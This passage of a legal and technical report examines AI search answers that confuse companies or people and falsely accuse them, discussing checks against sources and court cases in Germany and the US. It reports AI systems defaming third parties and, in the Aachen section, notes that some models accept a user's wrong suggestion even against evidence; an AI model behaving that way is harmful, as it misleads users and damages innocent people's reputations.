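The moderate check is clearly worth having, since it stops 80 false accusations and removes 45 true warnings. The strict check stops another 18 false accusations but removes another 180 true warnings, or ten for each additional false accusation it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the warnings are about. For example, someone who never learns that a roofer was fined for taking deposits might lose a deposit too.

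The probability p is also hard to estimate, because a model that has mistaken two companies for one may be very confident. Requiring specific evidence, such as a matching address or registration number, seems safer than relying on the model's confidence. If that evidence is missing, the system can leave out the accusation and still answer the rest of the question.

### Corrections that last

A correction has to cover more than the exact search in the complaint. The Aachen professor found similar false texts when he added other words to his search, and the publishers in Munich found one eight days after they had complained. Google told LG München I that the original overviews no longer appeared. The court replied that the texts vary and that, even by Google's account, the false statements might come back.

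Deleting one text is therefore not enough. A better correction would record the facts, for example that two companies are separate and that a particular article is about only one of them. The system could use this record when it identifies the company, retrieves passages and checks the finished answer. The correction would then apply however the question was worded, at least if the system recognised which company was meant.

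The operator could test the correction by searching for the company's name alone, with words such as "scam", "invoice" and "complaints", and with common misspellings. It would need to repeat each search several times, and again whenever it changed the model. It could adapt Amin's scoring method, in which each question about a person came with a list of companies that belonged to others with the same surname, and an answer failed if it named one of them. For a search engine, the test would have to allow sentences that mention the other company only to explain that it is separate.

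Blocking a name is simpler and works however a question is worded, as long as it includes the name, but it does more damage. If a search engine refused to answer questions about Corvane Roofing, the firm in Leeds would lose its accurate description and customers in Bristol would lose the warning about the fine. The block would also affect any other business with that name. An automatic correction like the one Microsoft added for Bernklau does less damage.

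Any correction process can be abused. The Bristol firm could falsely claim that the fine belongs to a different Corvane Roofing and ask for its removal, so the operator has to check complaints, which takes time. Hiding the accusation during the check would protect an innocent firm, but it would also leave a guilty firm's customers without a warning for a few days. A company that can prove its identity with a registration number should get a quick decision, because the operator only has to compare the number with the source.

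### Which checks would have stopped the Munich answer?

The judgment describes the sources behind the two overviews about Verlagshaus24 in enough detail to apply these remedies to them. The table lists the main accusations. Its descriptions of the sources come from the court's findings, and its last column is inferred from those findings.

| Accusation | What the sources contained | What would have stopped it |
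|---|---|---|
| Verlagshaus24 is "also known as" a similarly named company | No linked page connected the two | An ordinary support check |
| It sends unexpected invoices after phone calls | A law firm's article that did not mention the publishers | A filter by entity, or a check that the source is about this company |
| Customers slide unknowingly into subscriptions | Reviews about poor service and unfulfilled orders, but not about this | A support check limited to pages about the publishers |
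| It uses different names to avoid identification | Complaints about changed names and web addresses, but no link to the other companies' names | A support check, at least for the other companies' names |
| It doesn't unlock paid content and ignores letters | Possibly some anonymous reviews | A stricter standard of evidence for accusations |

A clarifying question would not have helped, because the user had already named the particular shop they meant.

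Company identifiers would probably have helped, because the publishers and the other firms are separate businesses. But the system would have needed to assign the right identifier to each page first. If its database had already merged the two similar names, every later step would have used the merged record.

Adding names to the passages might also have helped. The published judgment omits most of the title of the law firm's article, but the title presumably names another company. If it had been attached to every passage, that name would at least have been in the model's input when it wrote about the invoices. A filter would have been more reliable, because an article that never mentions the publishers would not have reached the model. Generating a separate answer for each company could also have worked, provided the model did not treat them as one company with two names.

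Checking an answer against its sources after it is written is most likely to work, because the check doesn't depend on what caused the error. It would have shown that no source supported "also known as" and that the article about invoices didn't mention the publishers. LG München I considered that Google could make this comparison without contacting the owners of the linked pages. It also found that Google had not done so even after the publishers complained, which matters for the company's legal duties. A comparison on 2 February, the day of the complaint, could have prevented the similar text that the publishers found on 10 February.

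The claims about locked content and unanswered letters are harder to prevent because they may have come from reviews that really were about Verlagshaus24. Neither a filter nor an ordinary support check would necessarily have removed them. A stricter standard would have required better evidence than anonymous posts, or wording that made clear where the claims came from. The overview would then not have begun with "Yes". It might have been two sentences stating that some reviewers complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor customer service, with links to their reviews.

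## Who is liable in Germany and the European Union?

In Germany, a company that offers AI search can be liable for a false accusation even if nobody at the company intended or noticed it. Regional courts in Munich and Aachen have ordered Google to stop publishing AI answers that wrongly applied claims about others to a publisher and a doctor. Both orders are interim, and a Berlin court took a different view of the same products in a trademark case. EU data protection law gives individuals further rights, but companies such as Verlagshaus24 can't use them.

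### Direct and indirect infringers

The Munich publishers relied on two sections of the German Civil Code that let the victim of an unlawful interference demand that it stop, without having to prove fault. German courts apply these sections to reputation and recognise that companies also have a "personality right", which protects their standing as businesses and employers. If Google breaches the order, the court can fine it up to €250,000 each time or detain its managers.

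German law distinguishes between direct infringers, who cause harm through their own conduct, and indirect infringers, who only contribute to someone else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a search engine operator that merely helps users find pages is an indirect infringer. The operator has to act only after someone points out a specific violation that is obvious at first glance.

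An operator loses that protection if it adopts the pages' content as its own. The test is whether a reasonable average user would think the operator had taken responsibility for it, and courts should be cautious about finding that the operator has. The Munich case therefore depended mainly on whose statement the AI Overview was.

### Google's defence

According to LG München I's record, Google mainly argued that it only runs a search engine, which automatically displays other people's information in response to queries. Google said it did not adopt this information as its own in an AI Overview, so it was at most an indirect infringer. It also argued that the publishers' complaints had not revealed an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the companies were connected and the publishers had not explained why the other statements were false.

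Google also denied that the statements were unlawful. It pointed to customers' complaints on review sites and in forums, and argued that the overview was based on such pages. It added that neither publisher was really affected, because the text did not name the parent company and named the subsidiary only in brackets.

Google also objected that the request was too vague, because the publishers had not specified the search terms or the underlying information. It denied that the texts were "assertions" by Google and wanted any ban limited to Germany. It argued that the case was no longer urgent and that there was no risk of repetition, since the original text had disappeared.

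At the hearing, Google's lawyers added that users can see the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. They also warned that liability would make AI in search impossible.

The court found that the request identified the statements precisely enough because it included copies of the overviews, and that both publishers were recognisable from the names of the shop and the imprint. It also found that the false text could reappear. Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it did, which is the usual way to remove the risk of repetition in German law. The court refused to limit the order to Germany because EU rules provide for other member states to recognise such judgments.

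### Why the overview was Google's own statement

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement for two reasons. First, its form differed from that of an ordinary results page, which shows links and short extracts. The overview answered the query with "Yes", summarised the accusations in its own words, sorted them under headings and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages had this structure. Second, Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

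The court's other reason, introduced with "above all", was that the overview contained claims found in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies. The law firm's article didn't mention the publishers, so the court doubted that an ordinary search would have shown it so prominently, if at all.

This second reason fits entity confusion particularly well. When a system applies a report about one company to a different company, the false link usually exists only in the answer, so the operator can't blame the source.

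It is less clear whether an overview that faithfully summarised a false page would also count as Google's own statement, but the ruling suggests it might. The claims about locked content and unanswered letters may have come from customer reviews, but the court held that Google had adopted them by formulating new statements that the reviews did not contain in those words, which almost any paraphrase does.

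Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning should go. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, points out that search engines have long used automated processes to rank and organise information. It considers it an open question whether combining information in natural language should automatically make the operator responsible for it. *KI Flash* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, reads the judgment more broadly and concludes that independently reworking search results can be enough to make the operator responsible, even if the AI has invented nothing.

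### Why the rules for search results did not apply

The Federal Court of Justice had protected search engines for two practical reasons. Operators have no contact with the people who run the pages they list, so they usually can't find out whether a claim is true. The internet would also be unusable without search engines, and a general duty to check every page would threaten them.

LG München I found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews. Google can compare an overview with the pages it is based on without contacting anyone. People can also search the web without overviews, because links already make the mass of information manageable. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* considers this the sharpest part of the reasoning, since the privilege ends once the service is no longer indispensable.

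Google could also point to a 2013 ruling on autocomplete, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine is responsible in principle for its suggested search terms but normally has to act only once it knows of a possible violation. The Munich court distinguished that case because the publishers were complaining about the answer that followed, not the suggested word "Betrugsmasche".

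The court also found that the links did not excuse Google. German courts have long recognised that some people read only the front page of a newspaper, so a publisher can be liable for a self-contained headline even if the article inside corrects it. The court applied the same principle to AI Overviews. It found that the overview was understandable on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. If users had to check every link, the feature would be much less useful.

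The court made this point without evidence about how people behave, but Pew Research Center's browsing data support it, since people rarely clicked the links in AI summaries.

### What Google had to do after the complaint

The judgment leaves unclear whether Google was liable before anyone complained. The court remarked that operators might be required to check a particular statement only after someone points out that it may be unlawful. It didn't have to decide this, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources.

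The court rejected Google's argument that it had to act only on obvious violations. Such a rule would leave some victims with nobody to sue. The publishers could not demand that the law firm change its article, because the article made no claim about them. If Google could also refuse to act until the error was obvious, the false statement could stay online even though no one had the right to make it.

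Entity confusion makes this problem worse because the error is often not obvious to readers. Someone who reads that Verlagshaus24 is "also known as" a company with a similar name can't tell from the sentence that the two are unrelated.

Grünecker suggests that this duty to check may matter more to operators than whether an overview counts as their own statement. That seems right for everyday practice, because an operator that receives a complaint can't simply reply that the error isn't obvious, whatever a higher court decides about complaints the operator never received.

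### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that transmit, temporarily copy or store other people's information. For example, a hosting company is not liable for illegal content uploaded by a user as long as the company doesn't know about it. Once the company finds out, it has to act quickly.

LG München I gave two separate reasons why the Act's exemptions did not protect Google. First, the exemptions expressly leave courts free to order a company to stop or prevent an infringement, which is what the publishers wanted. Second, the hosting exemption did not apply because Google had not merely stored someone else's content.

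The difference would matter in a claim for damages. A victim who wants compensation for lost sales couldn't rely on the power to order a company to stop, and would need the court's other reason, that the overview was Google's own content. A court that disagreed with the Munich court on this point could still ban a false answer, but it might refuse compensation for the period before the operator knew about it. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle how the Act applies to AI answers in every member state.

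### Fact, opinion and "indications"

German courts distinguish statements of fact, which evidence can prove or disprove, from opinions. A company usually has to accept a true statement of fact but not a false one. The constitution protects even harsh and exaggerated opinions, so a court must weigh free speech against the company's reputation. Courts treat a statement that mixes fact and opinion as an opinion if the evaluation dominates.

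| Statement about the publishers | Treated as | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are connected with the other companies | Fact | Banned | A sworn statement denied it, and Google offered nothing specific against it |
| They send invoices after phone calls that never took place | Fact | Banned | The source was about someone else |
| They demand payment again, change names, lock paid content and ignore letters | Fact | Banned | Google had to show that this was true and did not |
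| They are known for scams, or there are "indications" of scams | Opinion | Banned | It rested on the false connection |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Banned | It had no factual basis |
| They work with a particular debt collector | Fact | Not banned | The publishers had to show that this was false and did not |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | Reader's own conclusion | Not banned | The court did not find it in the texts |

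The court treated "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion because "dubious" is a value judgement. Google still lost because an opinion gets less protection when the facts behind it are false. The court added that an algorithm had produced the opinion and that it did not express anyone's conviction. It saw AI search mainly as a commercial activity and only secondarily, if at all, as a contribution to public debate. An operator may therefore have a weaker free-speech defence than a journalist who writes the same sentence.

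The overview of 26 January used the more cautious wording "there are indications of scams". The court banned this too, but only for the parent company, because the overview didn't name the subsidiary. The court considered the phrase together with the unhedged claim and gave no separate reasons for banning it.

The court quoted the Federal Constitutional Court, which regards a conclusion as an opinion if an average reader can recognise it as conjecture. This suggests that hedging can turn a factual claim into an opinion, but that doesn't help if the suspicion is based on documents about another company. The order is tied to the overviews it reproduces, so it doesn't prevent Google from reporting real indications of fraud.

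The claim about the debt collector failed because the publishers had the burden of proof. When a statement of fact seriously damages someone's reputation, German law requires whoever made it to show that it is true. The court did not consider working with a debt collector damaging, so the publishers had to show that they didn't work with one, but their sworn statement left this out.

The other unsuccessful claim concerned the sale of subscriptions "in a dubious way". The court found that the overviews did not contain this statement, then considered whether they implied it. A German court can ban an implied statement only if it is a statement of fact that the text forces on the reader, rather than an opinion that readers form for themselves.

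That rule could matter for answers that mislead by placing true sentences about different companies side by side. In the Corvane example, readers can hardly avoid concluding that the court fined the Leeds firm. That conclusion is a claim of fact, so a German court could probably ban it. If the answer only suggested that customers should be careful, a ban would be harder to justify.

### The appeal

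*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google publicly objected to the ruling. Google also announced an appeal. *Germany*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, lists the injunction as in force from 28 May 2026. The court in Aachen relied on the Munich judgment in September, and law firms that discussed the Aachen order in October mentioned no reversal of the Munich judgment.

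An appeal in the interim proceedings can go no further than Munich's higher regional court, because the Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear appeals about interim injunctions. The Federal Court could rule on the case only if the publishers or Google took it to full proceedings, which would also allow a more thorough examination of the evidence, including the customer reviews.

### The Aachen order on AI Mode

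The Aachen court went further than Munich in one respect by applying the same approach to AI Mode. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* reports that the court issued its order on 24 September 2026, without hearing Google first, over a false answer that attributed criminal proceedings for sexual coercion to the doctor. The court classified the claims as statements of fact and based its order on the Civil Code and the doctor's general personality right.

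The answer's sources resembled those in the Munich case. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the newspaper articles Google linked did not name the doctor. They were apparently about another former senior employee of the same hospital. Comparing the answer with its sources would therefore have shown that nothing in them connected the doctor with the crime.

According to Pfitzer, the judges also suggested that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI, which they thought would have identified the statements as false. They may be right about this case, but the check is unreliable in general. Xiao and Yu found that some models accept a user's wrong suggestion even when they can search for evidence against it. A guilty person could therefore get such a model to withdraw a true accusation. Comparing the statements with sources, as the Munich court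 described, is safer.

As in Munich, Google already knew about the complaint, so the order does not show what would have happened if the doctor had gone straight to court. Löffel Abrar also points out that the court did not decide whether the same applies to companies, although the firm sees no fundamental reason why it should not.

### Why Berlin decided differently

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) ruled in Google's favour. A perfume company had claimed that Google was infringing its trademarks and competing unfairly by listing cheaper imitations of its brands, with links to the sellers, in AI Overviews and AI Mode.

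Google would have been liable under EU trademark law only if it had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and the court found that it had not. The court reasoned that a reasonably attentive user recognises AI answers as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create its own content. It also found that Google had no decisive influence on the content of an answer, because this depended on which information from other websites matched the query.

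SKW Schwarz argues that the two rulings don't necessarily contradict each other. The Berlin texts contained little beyond the search results, whereas the Munich overviews included claims that no source supported, as well as advice. On this reading, both courts asked whether the text looked like a search result or an independent statement, and they ruled differently because the texts differed.

This explains the outcomes, but the courts disagree about some of the reasons. The Munich judges held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges relied on Google's lack of influence over the content. The Berlin judges also took the links as a sign that the content wasn't Google's, but the links made no difference in Munich.

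Even so, the Berlin ruling offers little help to an operator accused of defamation. The perfume company did not complain that the answers were false or about the wrong company. It also expressly told the court that the case was not about whether Google had failed to act after learning of other people's infringements, an important issue in both Munich and Aachen.

Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works and to the traditional distinction between publishers and intermediaries. The firm warns that treating every answer as the operator's own statement could encourage operators to remove too much content. It also cites an EU code of practice on AI-generated content, which does not treat an AI company as the author of everything its models produce. But the code isn't binding, and it concerns transparency and risk management, so it provides little guidance on who should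 be liable to the victim of a false statement.

### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm

The earliest of these cases was in Frankfurt, where on 10 September 2025 the regional court dismissed an interim application by plastic surgeons over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges found the text "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. But they thought a false overview could unfairly obstruct competition, because Google dominates the search market and overviews can reduce visits to other websites. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, companies could therefore use antitrust law against false AI texts. Such a claim depends on market power, so it would be of little use against a small chatbot company.

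The Hamburg case concerned Grok, a chatbot that answers users on the platform X. Grok had generated a statement that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign group. On 23 September 2025, the regional court prohibited the statement in an interim order based on Campact's personality right. Vetrugno describes the statement as a fabrication, so it does not seem to be a fact about another organisation that was wrongly attached to Campact.

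The higher regional court in Hamm is the highest-ranking court to rule so far. On 12 May 2026, it held a company responsible under unfair-competition law for what its own chatbot told people. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, so this case is the most likely to produce a ruling there. However, that ruling might not settle whether a search engine is liable for its summaries of pages about strangers, because its position differs from that of a business that uses a chatbot to deal with customers.

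| Court | Date | System | Legal basis | Result | Confused entities? | Interim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 10 September 2025 | AI Overviews | Antitrust law | Google won; liability possible in principle | No | Yes |
| Hamburg | 23 September 2025 | Grok | Personality right | Statement banned | No | Yes |
| Hamm | 12 May 2026 | A company's chatbot | Unfair-competition law | Company responsible; appeal allowed | None reported | No |
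| Munich I | 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews | Company's personality right | Most statements banned | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin II | 1 June 2026 | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Trademark and unfair-competition law | Google won | No | Yes |
| Aachen | 24 September 2026 | AI Mode | Personality right | Statements banned | Yes | Yes |

Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging, but does not discuss the Berlin decision. The courts also applied different laws to different kinds of statement. The German case law on false accusations caused by entity confusion consists of two interim orders, and the second relied on the first.

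### What people can claim under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies, so LG München I did not apply it. The Aachen doctor could have relied on it, as could a self-employed roofer or a managing director named as a fraudster in an AI answer.

The regulation requires personal data to be accurate. Whoever decides why and how to use the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. People can demand correction and, in some circumstances, erasure, for example if someone has processed their data unlawfully. The right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression and information. People can also ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from, which might reveal the document that led to a false answer.

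A victim can complain to a data protection authority for free or sue for compensation. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €250,000 per breach in the Munich order.

noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, has tested these rights against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could only block it, which would also have hidden other information about the person.

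In March 2025, noyb filed another complaint, with the Norwegian authority, about a much more serious falsehood. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his children. It mixed this story with correct details about his family and home town. noyb acknowledged that ChatGPT had stopped giving this answer once it began searching the web, but argued that the false information might still be in the model.

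Neither noyb complaint clearly involves entity confusion, and both concern what a model learned in training. Confusion between retrieved documents is a different problem, because the source data may be accurate. The articles in the Aachen case were about another man, so deleting them would not have corrected a false record about the doctor. He needed Google to stop connecting them with his name. The duty of accuracy should cover that connection, since it makes the answer false about him, but the noyb complaints don't test this.

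### Why the AI Act did not decide the case

The Munich publishers had no claim of their own under the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. The court noted that the Act was only partly in force. Even where it applied, it only allowed them to complain to a market surveillance authority. This option is in addition to the remedies in national law, so the publishers could still rely on the Civil Code. The court used the Act's definition of "provider" to describe Google's role in the AI when it attributed the overview to the company.

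## Who is liable in the United States and Canada?

A US court could probably hold the operator of an AI search tool liable for a false accusation, but none of the main lawsuits has ended that way. OpenAI won the only one that a court has decided on the evidence. In 2026, judges in Delaware and Illinois refused to dismiss suits against Google, which means only that the plaintiffs may gather evidence. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac dropped his suit before any court ruled on it.

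The publishers in Munich got an order against Google within four months of complaining, without having to prove that anyone at Google was at fault. US plaintiffs usually sue for money and have to prove fault, and US courts rarely ban a statement before trial.

### What a US plaintiff must show

A plaintiff must show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and harmed their reputation, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in *Defamation in the AI Era*. Defamation law is mostly state law, so the details vary by state.

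Entity confusion often makes falsity easy to prove, because public records show whom the accusation is really about. Wolf River Electric can point out that the attorney general's lawsuit names other solar companies. True facts can also form a false statement when combined, as in Jeffery Battle's case.

A plaintiff that shares its name with another company can have more difficulty showing that a statement is about it. "A court fined Corvane Roofing" is true of the firm in Bristol, so the Leeds firm would need evidence that readers thought the sentence referred to it. A search that included "Leeds" would help.

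Publication requires only that one person other than the plaintiff read the statement. Someone who finds a false answer by searching for their own name must therefore show that another person saw it, which may be difficult unless a customer or colleague comes forward.

The fault requirement depends on who is suing. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court held that public officials must prove "actual malice", and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; it does not require spite. The plaintiff must prove it with clear and convincing evidence.

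In 1974, the court let states set a lower standard for private plaintiffs, as long as they required some fault. Most chose negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The court reasoned that private people have less chance to defend themselves against a false claim than public figures, who have usually sought attention and can respond in the press. The same reasoning applies to a local roofer or a small solar installer, although a company that takes a prominent part in a public controversy can count as a public figure.

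Harm can be the hardest element to prove for people without measurable losses. Courts sometimes presume that a defamatory statement caused harm, but if the statement concerns a public matter, even a private plaintiff may need to prove actual malice to rely on that presumption. Plaintiffs who can't rely on it have to show real losses. The tort scholar John Goldberg, quoted in Reason, thinks a private person would have a strong claim if they could prove that an employer rejected them because of a false AI answer.

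### Why a complaint matters

A language model has no state of mind that a court can examine, so plaintiffs have to show what people at the company knew or should have known. Probably nobody at the company has seen the false sentence before someone complains.

A complaint can make the company itself aware that its AI's statements are false. Writing in Reason (2025) about a suit against Google, Eugene Volokh argued that continuing to publish false statements after executives and lawyers knew about them might be enough to show actual malice.

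This argument is limited because courts normally judge fault at the moment of publication, as Quinn Emanuel points out. A complaint in June therefore can't turn an answer from May into a knowing falsehood. But this rule should protect an AI search company less than a newspaper that printed an article once, because the company's tool writes new answers to later searches. Each answer that repeats the falsehood after a complaint looks like a fresh publication by a company that has been told about the error.

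The changing wording could still help the operator. If someone complains about a false murder conviction and a later answer calls them a drug dealer, the operator can argue that nobody had told it about the second claim.

A private plaintiff's claim depends on what reasonable care would have involved. Quinn Emanuel expects developers to defend themselves with evidence of their safeguards against false output. A victim of entity confusion can reply that the operator could have compared the accusation with the cited page. This more specific argument seems more promising than a general complaint that AI makes mistakes.

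### Both sides on Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". This is why a US plaintiff usually can't sue a social network over a user's post, even if the network ignored a complaint. But the protection doesn't cover content that the service helped to create.

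The argument for protecting AI search from liability is that it summarises other people's pages. Google won a similar dispute about ordinary search results in O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016). A legal index had listed Colin O'Kroley's lawsuit directly after a case about indecency with a child, and Google's extract ran the two entries together. He complained, but the extract stayed up. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because the text came from another website and Google's automatic trimming had not materially contributed to what made it harmful.

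But an AI answer consists of sentences that did not come from another website. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Another federal appeals court decision, Henderson v. Source for Public Data (2022), gives this view some support. The defendant sold background reports, and the plaintiffs alleged that it had replaced details of criminal charges with its own misleading summaries. The court allowed the case to continue because, on the alleged facts, the company had helped make the information inaccurate.

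An AI answer that only placed two accurate extracts side by side would resemble O'Kroley's case. The phrases "also known as" in the Munich overview and "However, Battle was sentenced" are more like the summaries in Henderson, because the system supplied the words that made the accusation false. The argument against protection therefore seems stronger for most entity confusion than for answers that faithfully repeat a false claim from someone else's page.

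The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) called the question undecided in January 2024, and Quinn Emanuel still called it unsettled two years later, after the Wolf River ruling. Lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025) think courts are moving towards distinguishing between hosting content and generating it. That prediction is reasonable, but confirming it would take an appeals court ruling on an AI answer.

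### Walters v. OpenAI

On 19 May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in the suit brought by Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as an accused embezzler. The court had refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024, so it had documents and testimony to consider when it ruled. Lambert lists three reasons for the ruling, any one of which would have defeated the claim.

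First, the answer did not count as a statement of fact in the circumstances. Under Georgia law, this depends on whether a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing "actual facts about the plaintiff", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025). The court applied this test to a reasonable reader in the position of Fred Riehl, the journalist who had asked ChatGPT for the summary.

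Riehl had several reasons to doubt the answer. He had seen ChatGPT's messages that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit and that the case was too recent for its training data. OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output. Riehl also knew from experience that the chatbot's output could be false, and he had a copy of the real complaint. He testified that he disbelieved the answer from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* summarises the court's conclusion that the answer had no defamatory meaning because its only reader did not believe it.

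Second, Walters could not prove fault. The court treated him as a public figure for this dispute and found no actual malice, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. It also found no evidence of negligence and rejected the argument that releasing software that can invent facts is enough to establish fault.

Third, Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

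The ruling is useful to AI companies, but it comes from one trial court and depends heavily on Riehl's circumstances. A homeowner who reads in an AI answer that a roofer was fined has no copy of the judgment to check it against and no message that the system failed to open the source. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is also a much weaker warning than ChatGPT's statement that it could not read the document. Volokh has argued that a communication can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. The Georgia court did not decide whether a company is liable when readers believe the answer, when many people see it, or when the company ignores a complaint.

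### Battle v. Microsoft and Wolf River v. Google

Battle's case against Microsoft is the clearest US case involving two people with similar names, but the court did not rule on defamation. On 23 October 2024 it ordered the parties into arbitration, a private process whose outcome may never become public. The order would not stop a victim who had never agreed to Microsoft's terms from going to court.

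Wolf River's suit is the most important pending case on entity confusion. Wolf River, a local business, alleges that the answers appeared in ordinary searches with links beside them and that customers cancelled contracts. If it can prove its allegations and a court treats it as a private figure, the case will have none of the main facts that helped OpenAI against Walters.

So far the courts have decided only that Google missed the deadline for moving the case from state to federal court. The time limit began with Wolf River's letter claiming more than $24 million in damages, according to *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). Minnesota's courts still have to decide whether the answers were false and whether Google was negligent.

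### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has brought two of these suits. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. He sued Google in Delaware two months later.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI made up both the accusations and their sources, so his lawsuit describes invention more than entity confusion. But the ruling discusses in detail what a complaint to the company can prove.

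Starbuck's suit against Google concerns 22 statements made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including accusations of rape and a false criminal record. It cites 2023 statements by Bard, Google's older chatbot, only as evidence that Google already knew it had a problem. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mistakenly attributes the 22 statements to Bard.

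Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else saw the 22 statements. He replied that two people had asked him about false claims from Google's AI, and that the AI had generated a statement that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted that this figure might be right, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a plaintiff's case is possible. The figure is very weak evidence because it came from a chatbot, which can produce false numbers as easily as false accusations.

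The argument about actual malice is more substantial. Starbuck says Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The judge had not seen the letters, but she found it possible that they listed the same accusations and reached the people responsible for the AI, who could have acted but did not. At trial, Starbuck will have to prove that particular people at Google knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. The judge did not decide whether it is enough that the company's lawyers knew.

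Google also relied on its warnings to users. Adams declined to consider them yet because nothing before the court showed which users had been shown which warnings. She distinguished Walters because the Georgia court had ruled after hearing evidence. She added that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement, so a claim there would not automatically fail if the reader was sceptical, as Riehl was.

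The ruling did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can. Google's three arguments concerned readers, actual malice and damages, so the ruling does not settle Section 230 either.

### Keene v. Google

The ruling in James Keene's case is more relevant to AI search because it is about ordinary Google queries. On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago allowed Keene's claim to continue over three AI Overviews that stated he was serving a life sentence, but not over a fourth that stated he had been convicted of drug trafficking. The fourth was presumably too close to the truth, since Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997, though the conviction was later expunged.

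Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the judge's reasons at length. Google argued that users would not take its overviews as fact because they carry a notice that they "may include mistakes". Test searches by Keene's lawyers showed no such notice. The judge left this factual dispute for later and analysed the overviews without the notice.

Google also argued that anyone could have found the errors by checking the linked Wikipedia page. The judge thought many ordinary users would have no reason to check. He also thought the links made the overviews look more factual, because they suggested that the text summarised something verifiable. The court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about links.

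He also rejected the comparison with Walters. A person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google wants a fact, whereas Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had received repeated signs that the chatbot was unreliable. If other courts accept this distinction, Walters will protect companies better for chatbot answers than for search engine answers, even when the same model writes both.

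Like the ruling in Starbuck's case, this one came before any evidence was presented. It carries somewhat more weight on this point because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible. The court did not decide whether Google was at fault. According to Bot Mutiny, the court treats Keene as a limited public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice.

Keene's amended complaint of 14 October 2026 focuses on that. It alleges that Google failed for 17 months to take reasonable steps to correct the errors, and it names people who saw the same or similar results. The most damaging allegation is that an overview repeated the claim about a life sentence about a year after his complaints. The newer descriptions of him as a drug kingpin are weaker evidence, because his 2025 complaints were about other statements. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by 15 October.

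### Mistaken identity in credit reports

US law dealt with computers that mistake one person for another long before AI search. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires agencies that compile reports for lenders, employers and landlords to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" about the person the report concerns. An agency that attaches a stranger's conviction to someone's file can therefore break the law even if the conviction is real.

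In November 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees credit reporting, advised that matching records to people by name alone does not meet this standard. It called the method especially unreliable for groups in which many people share a few surnames. The bureau withdrew the advice in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the Act still requires accuracy.

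The best-known case began in 2011, when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a dealership in California. The dealer ordered a credit report from TransUnion, and it carried an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealer refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names, not dates of birth.

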